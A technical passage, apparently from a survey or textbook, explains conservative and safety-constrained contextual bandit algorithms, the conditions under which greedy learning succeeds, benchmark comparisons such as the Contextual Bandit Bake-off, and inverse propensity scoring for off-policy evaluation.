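A news site's baseline is usually a policy that shows different headlines to different visitors. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to this case, assuming that expected rewards are linear in the features. Its algorithm, CLUCB, makes four calculations on each visit.

1. It builds a confidence set for the unknown weights, using the rewards from visits on which it made its own choice. This is the ellipsoid that OFUL uses.
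2. It finds the optimistic action, the one with the highest predicted reward under any weights in the set.
3. It computes the worst case. For each set of weights in the ellipsoid, it adds up the predicted rewards of all its own past choices and of the new action, and it takes the lowest total. To this it adds the rewards from the visits on which it followed the baseline, which it knows.
4. It compares the result with (1 − α) times what the baseline would have earned on all visits so far, including this one. If the worst case is at least that high, it plays the optimistic action. Otherwise it plays the baseline's action.

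With probability 1 − δ, the confidence set contains the true weights at every step, so the learner never breaks the requirement.

The check limits how much the learner can explore. Suppose, for example, that the baseline always earns the same known reward, α is 0.1, and a new action earns zero in the worst case. After n baseline visits and m trials, the learner is guaranteed a total of only n baseline rewards, and the check requires at least 0.9 × (n + m). So m can be at most n/9. The first trial is allowed after 9 baseline visits, and 1,000 baseline visits permit 111 trials.

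The limit loosens as the learner collects evidence. If the data show that the new actions earn at least half as much as the baseline, each trial uses up only 0.4 of a baseline reward instead of 0.9, and the same 1,000 visits allow 250 trials. At 80% of the baseline, they allow 1,000 trials. At 90% or more, a trial uses up nothing and the limit disappears. CLUCB also revalues past trials, so the 111 trials it first counted as worthless are credited with some reward once the lower bound rises.

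The published version of CLUCB starts more slowly than this. Kazerouni and colleagues assume that expected rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their check does not use these limits, so early on the worst weights in the set can predict negative rewards. If the baseline gets clicks on 5% of visits and the worst prediction for a new headline is −1, the first trial comes after 209 baseline visits instead of 9. Wu and colleagues avoid this by setting negative lower bounds to zero.

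### What caution costs

CLUCB's regret has two parts. On visits where it makes its own choice, it behaves like ordinary linear UCB, with regret of order d√T apart from logarithms. On the remaining visits it loses the gap between the best action and the baseline's. Kazerouni and colleagues prove that the number of these visits has a limit that does not depend on T. Ignoring logarithms, the total cost of caution is of order

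d² × Δ_high / (αr × (αr + Δ_low))

where r is the lowest expected reward of the baseline on any visit, and Δ_high and Δ_low are the largest and smallest gaps between the best action and the baseline's. (The published theorem has a misprint, which Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*; the formula here follows the proof.)

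The table gives the value of this expression without d², for a baseline that earns 0.5.

| Gap between the best action and the baseline | α = 10% | α = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 on every visit | 3.3 | 11.4 |
| 0.1 on every visit | 13.3 | 32.0 |
| Between 0 and 0.1, depending on the visitor | 40.0 | 160.0 |

When the baseline is good, the learner loses little by playing safe. The loss is larger when the baseline is ideal for some visitors and poor for others. The proof must then allow for a learner that gains nothing over the baseline on its own choices, and so builds up credit slowly, yet loses the full 0.1 whenever it plays safe. In that case, halving α quadruples the total loss from playing safe.

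The regret added by the safety requirement can be very large even if it doesn't grow with time. The published limit on the number of baseline visits is about 130 million when α = 0.1, δ = 0.1%, there are four features, the weight and feature vectors have length at most 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the gap is 0.1 on every visit. CLUCB did far better than that in simulations with four features and 100 actions. Over 40,000 rounds, its average regret came close to that of linear UCB after an initial cautious phase. CLUCB never broke the safety requirement, while linear UCB broke it in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, particularly when α was small.

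### If the baseline's reward is unknown

CLUCB requires the baseline's reward for each visitor as an input. Kazerouni and colleagues consider this reasonable for a policy that a company has run for a long time, but they also give a version that learns these rewards. It compares a pessimistic estimate of its own rewards with an optimistic estimate of those the baseline would have received on the same visits, and it also updates its confidence set after visits where the baseline chooses the action. The bound on the regret added by caution is still independent of T, but it is now of order d²Δ_high/(αr)², so a clear advantage over the baseline no longer reduces it. In simulations, Wu and colleagues found only a small difference in performance between their own versions with known and unknown baselines.

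The learner may also have to act before it knows the context, as when a farmer chooses seed using a weather forecast. *Stochastic Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2022) adapts CLUCB to handle this by averaging each action's features over the forecast. This adds a regret term that grows with the square root of the number of visits on which the learner makes its own choice. The safety check uses the same averages, so a run of weather worse than forecast can still push the actual total reward below the required level.

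### Making the check less wasteful

In practice CLUCB often plays the baseline for much longer than it needs to. Garcelon and colleagues showed why by simulating an algorithm that checked the requirement exactly, using the true expected rewards. Its regret was almost the same as that of ordinary UCB, so the requirement itself added little regret. Most of CLUCB's extra regret came from loose lower bounds.

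Suppose the baseline's click rate is 5%, a single new headline's is 6%, α is 0.1, and the estimates match the true rates. With δ at 5% and the simpler of the two confidence formulas in Wu and colleagues' paper, the learner needs about 250,000 baseline visits before it can show the new headline without restriction. With ordinary intervals of two standard errors, it needs about 750. A sensible figure lies somewhere between, because the ordinary intervals are too narrow for a check that must hold at every moment, while the formula allows for rewards much noisier than clicks.

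Garcelon and colleagues made two changes to CLUCB. The first is to how the algorithm values its past choices. CLUCB uses the worst weights in its confidence set, although it has already received the actual rewards. The new algorithm adds up those rewards and subtracts a margin for luck. This margin is smaller than CLUCB's by a factor of about √d, where d is the number of features, so with 100 features it is roughly a tenth as large.

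The second change applies when the optimistic action fails the check. On those visits, CLUCB falls back on the baseline and learns nothing new. The revised algorithm instead picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate among those that pass the check, provided that this estimate exceeds the baseline.

The proved regret bound is of the same order as before, so the evidence that these changes help comes from experiments. Garcelon and colleagues simulated 70 problems with ten actions each and reported the one where their method had the smallest advantage, a 51% cut in regret. Another test, built from 19,181 people's ratings of 40 jokes, used artificial noise. With α at 1%, the method's regret in that test was less than half of CLUCB's.

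They also relaxed the requirement. If a manager looks at the results only every few days, the learner needs to meet its target only at those checkpoints. Suppose there is a checkpoint every 1,000 visits, α is 0.1, and new actions may be worth nothing. The learner can run 100 trials immediately and then play the baseline for the other 900 visits. If the checkpoints are far enough apart, the bound no longer includes any added loss from caution. But the learner must know the minimum time between checkpoints. If the manager can look at any moment, the original requirement applies.

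### Expected rewards and received rewards

The guarantees for Conservative UCB and CLUCB cover expected rewards, but actual clicks vary by chance. A baseline with a 5% click rate has an expected 50 clicks in 1,000 visits. If the target were 90% of that, or 45 clicks, the baseline itself would miss it about one time in five.

Du, Wang and Huang (2020), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, guarantee that the reward actually received meets the target with certainty, not just with high probability. Their method, GenCB, can wrap around any bandit algorithm. It allows a new action only if the total reward so far would still meet the target after a reward of zero on this visit. With α at 0.1 and a baseline reward of exactly 0.5, the first trial comes after 9 baseline visits, as before. If that trial yields 1, the learner can try new actions on the next two visits, even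 if the first of them yields 0. If the first trial yields 0, the learner must return to the baseline for another 9 visits.

This guarantee needs no confidence set, so a wrong reward model cannot break it. The expected regret added by caution is again independent of T. However, the baseline's reward must be a known constant, or at least stay within a known range above zero. A bank deposit, one of Du and colleagues' examples, meets this condition, but a headline does not, because a visitor shown the baseline headline may not click.

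### Limits on every decision

All these guarantees concern totals. A stage-wise constraint applies a limit to each decision separately.

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) studies safety limits that depend linearly on unknown parameters, so the learner does not know at first which actions are safe. Its algorithm, Safe-LUCB, gradually expands its estimate of the safe set. Suppose side effects equal the dose times an unknown factor and must not exceed 10, and doctors know that a dose of 1 is safe. If trials at that dose show that the factor is at most 4, the learner can try doses up to 2.5. Side effects at 2.5 are larger relative to the noise, so trials there give a more precise estimate of the factor. If the upper bound then falls to 3, the learner can try doses up to 3.3.

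This works because a trial at one dose gives information about the next. When trials of one option give no information about another, a per-decision limit can make exploration impossible. For example, if a site requires every headline to have an expected click rate of at least 4.5%, and its model treats each headline separately, it can never show a new one, because the worst case is no clicks. A cumulative constraint could allow the trial if earlier visits had produced enough clicks above the required minimum.

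Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, require every decision to meet a reward floor based on the baseline. Regret is still of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, and their Thompson sampling algorithm plays the baseline action only on the order of log T times, compared with √T for earlier methods. A reward floor is easier to handle than a separate limit on harm, because the action with the highest reward always meets a floor below its own reward. When choosing a drug dose under a limit on side effects, by contrast, the learner may not yet be able to show that the best dose respects the limit.

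The stronger protection needs more prior knowledge. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) says that the methods of Amani and colleagues and the stage-wise work of Pacchiano and colleagues rely on a known safe action and on confidence sets for a linear model of cost.

### Limits on the cost that occurs

A stage-wise constraint limits the expected cost of each decision, but the actual cost can still exceed the limit. If a dose's expected side effects are exactly at the limit and the noise is symmetric, about half the patients who receive it will have side effects above the limit. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) therefore requires the actual cost of each decision to stay within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ.

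In their model, a higher dose increases both the average cost and its variability. The dose scales the patient's cost by a known factor g between 0 and 1. A dose is acceptable if

g × (expected cost at full dose + κ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ limit

where κ measures how noisy the cost is. Suppose the expected cost at full dose is 1, κ is 0.5 and the limit is 0.5. A rule based on expected cost would allow g = 0.5. With δ at 1%, the stricter rule allows only about 0.2. Since the learner does not know the expected cost, it uses the highest value in its confidence set and starts with an even lower dose. It needs no separate knowledge of a safe action, because a dose of zero has no cost in this model.

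In simulations, the cost exceeded the limit on 0.02% of decisions, compared with 13% to 24% for a method that limited only the expected cost. The stricter rule results in a smaller dose, but regret doesn't reflect this reduction because Dragazis and Pacchiano compare the learner with the best policy that obeys the same rule. The guarantee also allows occasional harm, since 10,000 decisions could include 100 violations at a δ of 1%.

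The paper has no medical trial. Its test with real data used records of ageing batteries, with electric current as the dose and temperature as the cost. Dragazis and Pacchiano fitted a linear model to about half of the data and treated that model as the truth when they tested the algorithm. The test shows that the method can run with more than 2,000 features, but not what happens if costs are not linear.

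### Violations that cancel out

Some operators have no baseline to match but need to keep an unwanted outcome within a limit. A building manager, for instance, might want to save energy while limiting the hours in which rooms are too hot or too cold. Earlier algorithms for this problem penalize the unwanted outcome more heavily after exceeding the limit and less after staying below it. Their guarantees cover the sum of the amounts over and under the limit, which can cancel out. A policy that alternates between one unit over and one unit under has a sum near zero, although it exceeds the limit half the time.

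Pandit and colleagues count only the overruns, so savings on some rounds don't offset overruns on others. Their algorithm adds a penalty on predicted cost to SquareCB. On each round it finds the smallest penalty that brings the predicted average cost of its random choice within the budget, ignoring past savings. They prove that total overruns are of order √(KTE), where E is the extra squared prediction error from SquareCB's regret bound. The average overrun per round therefore shrinks towards zero if the model learns well, though early overruns can still happen. The basic version averages cost over contexts, so it may exceed the budget in some of them, but another version applies the budget to each context.

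They tested it in two simulators, where it chose among six controllers for a small drone and eight thermostat schedules for a building. Two earlier methods had six to nine times as many total overruns. For the drone, the new method settled within 1,000 episodes. The earlier methods took about 10,000, and more than half of their overruns occurred in that period.

The algorithm needs an upper limit on the penalty, which in the proof depends on the margin by which some policy can stay below the budget. When Pandit and colleagues deliberately set the limit too low in the building test, discomfort stayed at nearly three times the budget for the whole run. An operator who does not know the margin could set the limit too low by accident.

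### Control groups and changing conditions

Das and colleagues' method for farmers whose circumstances drift over the seasons also includes a safety requirement. For each farmer and each decision, the expected reward must reach a set fraction of what a baseline policy would give. The baseline's reward is unknown, so the algorithm uses an optimistic estimate of it, which makes the requirement stricter. The algorithm then lowers the probability of choosing actions whose pessimistic reward estimates fall below the required level.

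This reduces violations but does not prevent them. Das and colleagues prove that the expected number of violations is of order d, up to logarithmic factors. Violations occur partly because, when some actions lack data, the algorithm reserves half of its probability for them, whether or not they meet the requirement. In simulations with ten users and five actions, the violation rate fell to zero after an initial period of exploration. The comparison algorithms, which were not designed to meet the requirement, kept violating it.

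The proof assumes that drift does not change average rewards, and Das and colleagues argue that a control group can make this assumption more realistic. If every site also runs the standard treatment, the learner can use the difference in yield between the new treatment and the control as its reward. A drought then has no effect on the reward, provided that it lowers every yield by the same amount.

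### When the assumptions fail

If the linear model is wrong, the guarantee can fail without triggering the check. In the earlier example, headline B beats A on phones but loses to it on desktops. A model that adds a headline effect to a device effect cannot represent this pattern. Suppose the baseline shows each group its better headline, which earns 7%, and the site uses this model in the version of CLUCB that estimates the baseline's reward.

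After an initial test with equal data on all four combinations, the model predicts a click rate of 5.5% for the baseline and 6% for showing B to everyone. The learner switches to B on desktops, which easily passes the check. The prediction for B is right, but the baseline would have had a click rate of 7%, so the site is getting 86% of its baseline clicks, below the required 90%. Showing B more often does not correct the error, because the error is in the estimate for A.

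If the site had measured the baseline's 7% separately, the check would have compared 6% with a target of 6.3% and sent some visitors back to the baseline. Knowing the baseline's reward therefore gives some protection against a bad model, and the regret bounds do not reflect this protection.

That protection lasts only while the measurement is up to date. Suppose the site recorded a baseline rate of 5%, and a major story then raises the actual rate to 8%. A learner that gets 5% still appears to match the baseline, although its rate is less than two-thirds of what the baseline would now get. A small random share of traffic that always receives the baseline would reveal the change, but those visitors would not benefit from anything the system learned.

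Wu and colleagues give one method whose guarantee holds even if an adversary changes the rewards of new actions arbitrarily, though the baseline's reward must stay fixed. Like GenCB, the method checks the rewards received so far. In their bound, the extra regret from caution rises from order K/(αμ₀) to order K/(αμ₀)², ignoring logarithmic factors.

None of these methods can detect an error in the reward itself. If a fault counts each click on a new headline twice, a headline with a true click rate of 3% appears to get 6% and passes a 4.5% floor. The site then violates the requirement even though the recorded rate satisfies it. Tests on logged data before deployment may miss the problem too, because they can use the same faulty number.

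### Spending the credit

A cumulative constraint can allow a long run of bad decisions even if every assumption holds, and the better the learner has performed so far, the longer that run can be. Suppose a learner matches the baseline exactly for a million visits with α at 0.1. It could then get no clicks at all on the next 111,111 visits without breaking the requirement. On a site with a million visits a day, that is 2 hours and 40 minutes. If the learner had beaten the baseline by 20% over those million visits, it could go 333,333 visits without a click, or 8 hours.

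A learner that follows its confidence set would have little reason to spend its credit on poor actions while conditions stay the same, because it would already have evidence against them. The danger comes after a sudden change or a faulty update, when credit built up earlier offsets the new losses. An operator could limit this by resetting the total every day, but the learner would then have to build up credit again each day before its first exploratory trials. Rollback rules based only on recent results address the same problem from outside the algorithm.

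A limit on the total loss also allows the losses to fall on one group of visitors. With α at 0.1, a policy could match the baseline for 90% of visitors and show the other 10% headlines they never click. If all visitors would have clicked at the same rate under the baseline, the policy's total is exactly 90% of the baseline's, so the policy could continue indefinitely.

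## When little exploration is enough: theory and benchmark tests

A safety check that limits exploration does little harm if the learner hardly needs to explore. Several proofs and one large benchmark study suggest that this is fairly common. Because visitors differ, even a greedy policy shows different headlines to different people, and sometimes this provides all the comparisons the learner needs.

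### Covariate diversity

Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017) showed in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* that a greedy learner with two actions always succeeds under a condition they call covariate diversity (a covariate is a feature).

Suppose a site chooses between two headlines using a single feature x, which is 1 for phone readers and −1 for desktop readers, and the two groups are equally large. The reward is the click rate relative to the site's average, which the model predicts as a weight times x. Under this model, a headline that is two points above average on phones must be two points below average on desktops. A greedy policy shows the headline with the larger estimated weight to phone readers and the other to desktop readers, so each headline gets half the visits whatever the current estimates are.

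Now suppose that headline A is average on both devices and headline B is two points above average on phones, but unlucky early results give B a negative weight. The site then shows B on desktops, where it does badly. Under the model, doing badly on desktops is evidence that B does well on phones, so the data from this mistake raise B's weight until the site shows B on phones and A on desktops.

The general condition concerns the feature vector X of a random visitor. There must be a positive number λ₀ such that, for every vector u,

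smallest eigenvalue of E[XXᵀ × 1(Xᵀu ≥ 0)] ≥ λ₀

where 1(…) equals 1 for visitors who meet the condition in brackets and 0 for the rest. The vector u divides the visitors into two groups, with a flat boundary through zero. The smallest eigenvalue measures how far the contexts in one group spread out in the direction where they spread least. However the boundary runs, each group must therefore contain visitors who vary in every direction. In the device example, λ₀ is 0.5. Uniform and bell-shaped distributions centred on zero also qualify, as do independent features that are 1 or −1 with equal probability.

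With two actions, a greedy policy divides visitors in this way, because it picks the action with the higher predicted reward and the boundary is where the predictions are equal. Each action then gets at least a fixed share of visits, and those visitors vary enough for the policy to learn all of that action's weights. Bastani and colleagues assume that rewards are linear, contexts come from a fixed distribution, and near-ties are rare, meaning that the share of visitors for whom the two actions' expected rewards differ by less than κ is at most proportional to κ. Under these assumptions, they prove that regret grows only as log T, a rate no algorithm can improve on. If near-ties are common, regret can rise to order √T for greedy and other algorithms alike. A similar result holds for logistic models, which suit clicks better than linear ones.

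The argument fails when there is a third action. If the estimated weights in the device example are 2, −2 and 0, a greedy policy shows the first headline on phones and the second on desktops. It never shows the third headline, even if that headline's true weight is 5.

### An action that looks bad in every context

The condition also rules out an intercept, a constant term that lets one headline be better than another for everybody. This is a serious restriction because real headlines differ in general appeal. With an intercept, a headline can look bad in every context, and a greedy policy then never tries it again.

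In the earlier example, headline A has a click rate of 5% on both devices, while B has 9% on phones and 3% on desktops. Suppose the site keeps a separate estimate for each headline on each device and starts by showing B to 20 phone readers. With probability 0.15, none of them clicks. B's estimate on phones is then zero, so the site stops showing it there and loses four clicks per hundred phone visits. It eventually drops B on desktops too, where B really is worse. Phone and desktop readers keep arriving in equal numbers, but this variety doesn't help, because the site's estimates favor A on both devices.

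Slivkins and colleagues give an exact test for whether this kind of failure can occur. They define a decoy as an alternative set of reward rates that matches the true rates for everything some inferior policy does, but would make that policy the best one. In the example, rates of 5% for A and zero for B are a decoy. Under those rates the best policy is to show A to everyone, and a site that does so will see 5% whether the decoy or the true rates hold. When the number of possible reward functions is finite and the true one is among them, greedy learning's regret grows more slowly than T, whatever data it starts with, if and only if no decoy exists.

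If there is a decoy, a greedy policy that starts with one sample of each action in each context has some chance of getting stuck forever. The proof shows only that this chance is above zero, so it may be tiny. Slivkins and colleagues show that without decoys, the greedy policy works, but so does any algorithm that stops choosing an action once the data have shown it to be inferior. Linear models with sufficiently varied contexts have no decoys, but models that assume only that similar contexts have similar rewards almost always have them.

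### Greedy-First: exploring only after a warning

An operator usually can't check these conditions in advance. Bastani and colleagues therefore designed Greedy-First, which starts greedy and monitors its own data.

1. For the first t₀ visits, it follows the greedy policy.
2. After that, it computes XᵀX for each action on every visit, where the rows of X are now the contexts in which it chose that action.
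3. If the smallest eigenvalue for any action falls below λ₀t/4, where t is the number of visits so far, it switches permanently to an algorithm with forced exploration. Otherwise it stays greedy.

In the device example, XᵀX is the number of times the site has shown a headline, and the threshold is t/8, so Greedy-First checks that each headline has been shown on at least one visit in eight. With more features, the count alone is not enough. A headline shown a million times, but only to phone readers, would still fail the test because those data contain no information about desktop readers.

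The operator rarely knows λ₀, so Bastani and colleagues suggest estimating it from the first t₀ visits, as half the smallest eigenvalue divided by t₀. This delays the warning, because if a headline gets no showings after visit t₀, its eigenvalue stays the same and the threshold doesn't reach it until visit 8t₀. With t₀ at 1,000, the site would go 7,000 visits without showing the headline before it began to explore.

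Greedy-First has regret of order log T even without covariate diversity, provided that the data satisfy the usual assumptions of the algorithm it switches to. With two actions and covariate diversity, it very probably never explores. But it always switches if some action is inferior for everyone, because any good learner shows such an action less and less. Its test for switching cannot distinguish a headline that the site was right to drop from one that it dropped through bad luck. Bastani and colleagues suggest that when the test gives a warning, the operator could either explore the neglected action or discard it.

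In simulations with two actions, three features and 10,000 visits, plain greedy had the lowest regret when covariate diversity held, and Greedy-First matched it because it never switched to exploring. With an intercept added, plain greedy's regret grew in proportion to time. Greedy-First then did best, although it switched in only 69 of 1,000 runs in one version and 139 in another. In most runs, greedy learning was good enough, and an algorithm that always explores would have wasted visits.

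Tests on medical records gave mixed results. Greedy and Greedy-First did best on data about brain waves and eye movements. On recordings of fetal heart rate, plain Greedy got stuck on a poor policy, and exploration seemed necessary in nearly every run.

### Smoothed analysis: small random differences between contexts

Covariate diversity requires that each of two actions be better for a substantial share of visitors. Smoothed analysis assumes a weaker kind of variety. The contexts can follow almost any pattern, but a small random amount is added to every feature, and the algorithm is judged on its average performance. Kannan and colleagues showed in 2018 that greedy learning has regret of order √T in this setting.

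In *Greedy Algorithm Almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits*, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2020) prove that a greedy learner that updates in batches has nearly the same regret as any other algorithm on the same problem, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the size of the random differences. In their model, each action has its own feature vector, but all actions share a single set of weights, so showing one headline also gives information about the others. The same headline can be the best one for every visitor. Regret is averaged over a known prior distribution of the weights.

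The proof shows that the greedy learner's data can be used to simulate the data any rival algorithm would collect. If two visitors have feature vectors x₁ and x₂ and rewards r₁ and r₂, the average of r₁ and r₂ has the right expected value for a visitor whose features are halfway between theirs. The average has too little noise, but adding artificial noise corrects this. With enough varied visitors, similar combinations can simulate the reward for any context the rival might have chosen. One batch of greedy data can therefore replace one visit under the rival algorithm, so after t visits in batches of Y, the greedy learner has at least as much information as the rival would after t/Y visits.

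The required batch size, Y, is of order 1/ρ², where ρ is the standard deviation of the random differences. If ρ is 0.1, Y is about 100, ignoring logarithms. If a rival algorithm has regret √T, the greedy learner's regret is then at most Y × √(T/Y), which is ten times as high. Halving ρ would double this bound.

Raghavan and colleagues prove a regret bound of order T^(1/3), lower than the usual √T, for the case where the random differences are independent across actions. If all actions share the same random difference, no algorithm can do better than √T in the worst case. Independent differences tend to break near-ties between actions, but a shared difference changes every action's reward by the same amount, so the near-ties remain.

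The random differences must also affect the rewards. A site could not meet the condition by adding noise to its visitor records, because the noise would not change whether visitors click. A yes-or-no feature such as device type doesn't meet the condition either.

### The Contextual Bandit Bake-off

These theorems don't show how often real data are varied enough. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) tested this by turning ordinary classification datasets into bandit problems in which each possible label is an action. The learner sees an example's features, picks a label, and finds out only whether that label is correct. Its score is its average error over one pass through the shuffled data, including the errors it makes while learning.

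They used 525 such datasets from OpenML, a public repository, covering medicine, gene expression, text and sensor readings, among other subjects. They added five datasets in which an example can have several correct labels and three in which some errors cost more than others. All methods used linear models in Vowpal Wabbit, a program that updates its model after every example. The main comparison covered five methods:

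- Greedy, which breaks ties at random but never explores on purpose.
- Epsilon-greedy, with 2% random choices in the standard setting.
- RegCB, which considers all models that fit the past data nearly as well as the best one and takes the action with the most optimistic prediction. LinUCB is a special case.
- Bagging, which approximates Thompson sampling with several models, most of them trained on random resamples of the data.
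- Cover-NU, a form of policy cover that chooses only among actions its policies recommend, with no random choice among the rest.

For each pair of methods, Bietti and colleagues counted the datasets on which one had a significantly lower error rate, using an approximate test at the 5% level. At an error rate of about 20%, a difference must be roughly three percentage points to be significant on 1,000 examples, and roughly one point on 10,000. Many of the datasets are small, so the test often found no significant difference.

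RegCB ranked first in Bietti and colleagues' comparison, and greedy was a close second. On 324 classification datasets that they had not used to choose the settings, RegCB beat greedy on 16 and lost on 8, with no significant difference on the other 300. Greedy beat epsilon-greedy on 59 and lost on 6. Bastani and colleagues cite the study as showing that greedy outperformed a wide range of algorithms on more than 400 datasets, but these counts support the weaker conclusion that greedy was seldom clearly worse.

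It did fail on some datasets. Cover-NU beat it on 33 of the 324, sometimes by a large margin. RegCB had similar failures. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the linear model may have been wrong for these data, and that policy cover is less affected by this error.

Greedy's second place also depended on how losses were encoded. The models start by predicting zero for everything. In the main comparison, a wrong label had a loss of 0 and a correct one −1, which is equivalent to scoring a click as 1 and no click as 0. The model therefore predicts that an untried action will fail. This is often a good first guess, but it can keep a greedy learner from ever trying the action. When a wrong label had a loss of 1 and a correct one 0, the model predicted that untried actions would succeed, which encouraged greedy to try them. Most methods still did worse overall with this encoding, and greedy fell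 much further behind RegCB, beating it 5 times and losing 69 times.

### The 2020 re-test

Foster and colleagues repeated the experiment to test their own algorithm, AdaCB, and added SquareCB to the comparison. They used 516 of the datasets, dropping nine whose labels were in fact rounded numbers. They chose the best settings for each method separately on each dataset.

The table gives greedy's significant wins minus its losses against four other methods. "Fixed" means each method used the same settings on every dataset, except for its learning rate, and "tuned" means it used the best settings for each dataset. The numbers in brackets are the costs of a correct and a wrong label.

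| Greedy against | Bake-off, fixed (−1, 0) | Bake-off, tuned (−1, 0) | Bake-off, tuned (0, 1) | Re-test, tuned (0, 1) | Re-test, three or more actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegCB | −7 | −30 | −124 | −122 | −48 |
| Policy cover | +10 | −93 | −150 | −127 | −51 |
| Bagging | +50 | −22 | −75 | −50 | −19 |
| Epsilon-greedy | +54 | +58 | +5 | −4 | −6 |

Greedy dropped from second place to near the bottom, and it came last on datasets with three or more actions. Harder data explain only a small part of this drop. The Bake-off also tested the methods on datasets with three or more actions under fixed settings, where greedy was only 5 behind RegCB and 6 behind Cover-NU, and 18 ahead of epsilon-greedy. Most of the drop appears once the methods are tuned and the costs are 0 and 1, and the Bake-off's own results under those conditions are close to the re-test's.

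Tuning favors methods with more settings. Greedy has none apart from its learning rate, while AdaCB had 36 combinations, and choosing the best of 36 runs on the same data also rewards luck. A live site cannot replay its visitors to find the best setting, so the fixed-settings comparison is closer to what an operator could expect at launch. The tuned comparison shows how well each method could do if the operator happened to choose good settings.

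The top of the ranking depended more on the difficulty of the data. Across all 516 datasets, RegCB came first, with 20 more wins than losses against AdaCB. On the datasets with three or more actions, AdaCB came first, with 21 more wins than losses against RegCB and 23 more against SquareCB. SquareCB is guaranteed to achieve the optimal worst-case regret rate and RegCB is not, yet RegCB had 71 more wins than losses against SquareCB across all the datasets. Foster and colleagues think that many of the datasets are easy for exploration and that RegCB takes advantage of this.

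### Results from 2025 and 2026

Policy cover needs no correct reward model, but its regret bound is of order √T even when the problem is easy. Girard, Bibaut and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits*, proved a much smaller regret bound for another method that compares policies directly. The method chooses its next policy by a cautious estimate of each candidate's value, penalizing policies on which it has little relevant data rather than adding a bonus for uncertainty. For policies with a fixed number of parameters, its regret can be as low as order log² T. The proof requires any policy with close to the best expected reward to choose actions with probabilities similar to the best policy's. It does not require a minimum probability for each action, although in practice the candidate policies need some randomness of their own.

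Newer tests have not produced a stable ranking. *Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual Bandits* (2026) compared five exploring algorithms on 18 datasets, measuring how close each came to a learner that saw every correct label. AdaCB, RegCB and two others each came closest on four datasets, and SquareCB came closest on two. Most differences were small.

A better prediction model may matter more than the exploration rule. *PFN-TS* (2026) combines Thompson sampling with a neural network pretrained on tables of data. It had the lowest regret on six of eight OpenML datasets, but did poorly on one with seven actions and very uneven rewards. In such problems, a learner can easily overlook an action that is rarely right.

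### What converted datasets leave out

Of the 525 classification datasets in the Bake-off, 404 have only two actions. Exactly one of the two is correct, so a wrong choice reveals that the other was right. Slivkins and colleagues mention problems of this type, in which two expected rewards have a known sum, as a case where greedy learning succeeds. The Bake-off's models estimated each action separately, so they did not use this information directly. A news site never has such information, because both of its headlines may fail.

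Rewards in the benchmark datasets are also much easier to tell apart than click rates. With two labels, random guessing is right half the time, while a good classifier may be right 90% of the time. A live site may need to distinguish a 6% click rate from a 5% one. That can't be done reliably with 1,000 examples, and 364 of the datasets have that many or fewer.

Bietti and colleagues say a key limitation of their benchmark is that nothing changes over time. They shuffled each dataset, which removes any trend, and the learner received each result immediately. Change can hurt greedy learning most. A site may be right to drop a headline about a distant storm, but if the storm turns towards its readers, nothing prompts a greedy policy to try the headline again. The benchmark also uses a fixed set of labels, whereas a news site gets new headlines every day, each with no data of its own. Finally,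 the benchmark score doesn't measure how useful random choices are for evaluating other policies later, and a greedy log contains almost none of the comparisons needed for that.

A wrong label in a benchmark harms nobody, and an average score can hide who would be harmed in live use. Bastani and colleagues also tested their methods on patient records for warfarin, a blood thinner, with three dose levels as the actions. Plain greedy had the lowest regret, but it never gave any patient the high dose. Few patients needed that dose, so ignoring it added less regret over the length of the dataset than learning when to use it. Greedy-First detected the lack of data on the high dose, began to explore, and scored worse. The reward counted every wrong dose equally. Bastani and colleagues point out that greedy would do badly if mistakes were more harmful for the patients who need the high dose.

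## Judging a policy from logged data before it is deployed

Before deploying a new policy, a team would like to know whether the policy will get more clicks than the current one. The team's only evidence is the log of what earlier visitors saw and did.

The simplest method is to average the clicks on visits where the logged headline matches the new policy's choice. This estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the logging policy (the one running when the site collected the data) showed a sports headline to 90% of phone readers and 10% of desktop readers, the two groups are equally large, and the headline's click rate is 8% on phones and 2% on desktops. A new policy that shows the headline to everyone would get a 5% click rate, but the method estimates 7.4% because 90% of the matching visits come from phones.

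### Inverse propensity scoring

The usual correction, which policy cover also uses, divides each reward by the propensity of the action that produced it. A click from a phone reader counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.1 clicks, and a click from a desktop reader counts as 10. With 1,000 visitors of each kind, the log would contain 72 phone clicks and 2 desktop clicks on this headline. These count as 80 and 20, for a total of 100 clicks over 2,000 visits, which gives the correct click rate of 5%.

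For a policy π and a log of N visits, the estimate is

V̂(π) = (1/N) × Σ 1(a_t = π(x_t)) × r_t / p_t

where p_t is the logged propensity and 1(…) equals 1 if the logged action matches the new policy's choice and 0 if it does not. It takes two lines to show that the estimate is unbiased. For a visitor with context x, the expected value of one term over the logging policy's random draw is

Σ_a p(a|x) × 1(a = π(x)) × r_a / p(a|x) = r_π(x)

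and the average of r_π(x) over visitors is the expected reward of π.

The propensity cancels in the first line only if every action that π might take had a positive probability and the recorded probability is the one the system actually used. If the log shows twice the true probability, each click counts for half of what it should. The derivation requires no model of how visitors behave. If the new policy also randomizes, the indicator divided by the propensity is replaced by π(a|x)/p(a|x), called the weight. The average stays correct even if the logging policy was learning as it collected the data, although the usual confidence intervals may then fail.

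### How much exploration an estimate needs

The correction makes the estimate noisier. For rewards of 0 or 1, if the new policy's click rate is v and its choices all had propensity p, the variance of one term is v/p − v², which grows as p shrinks.

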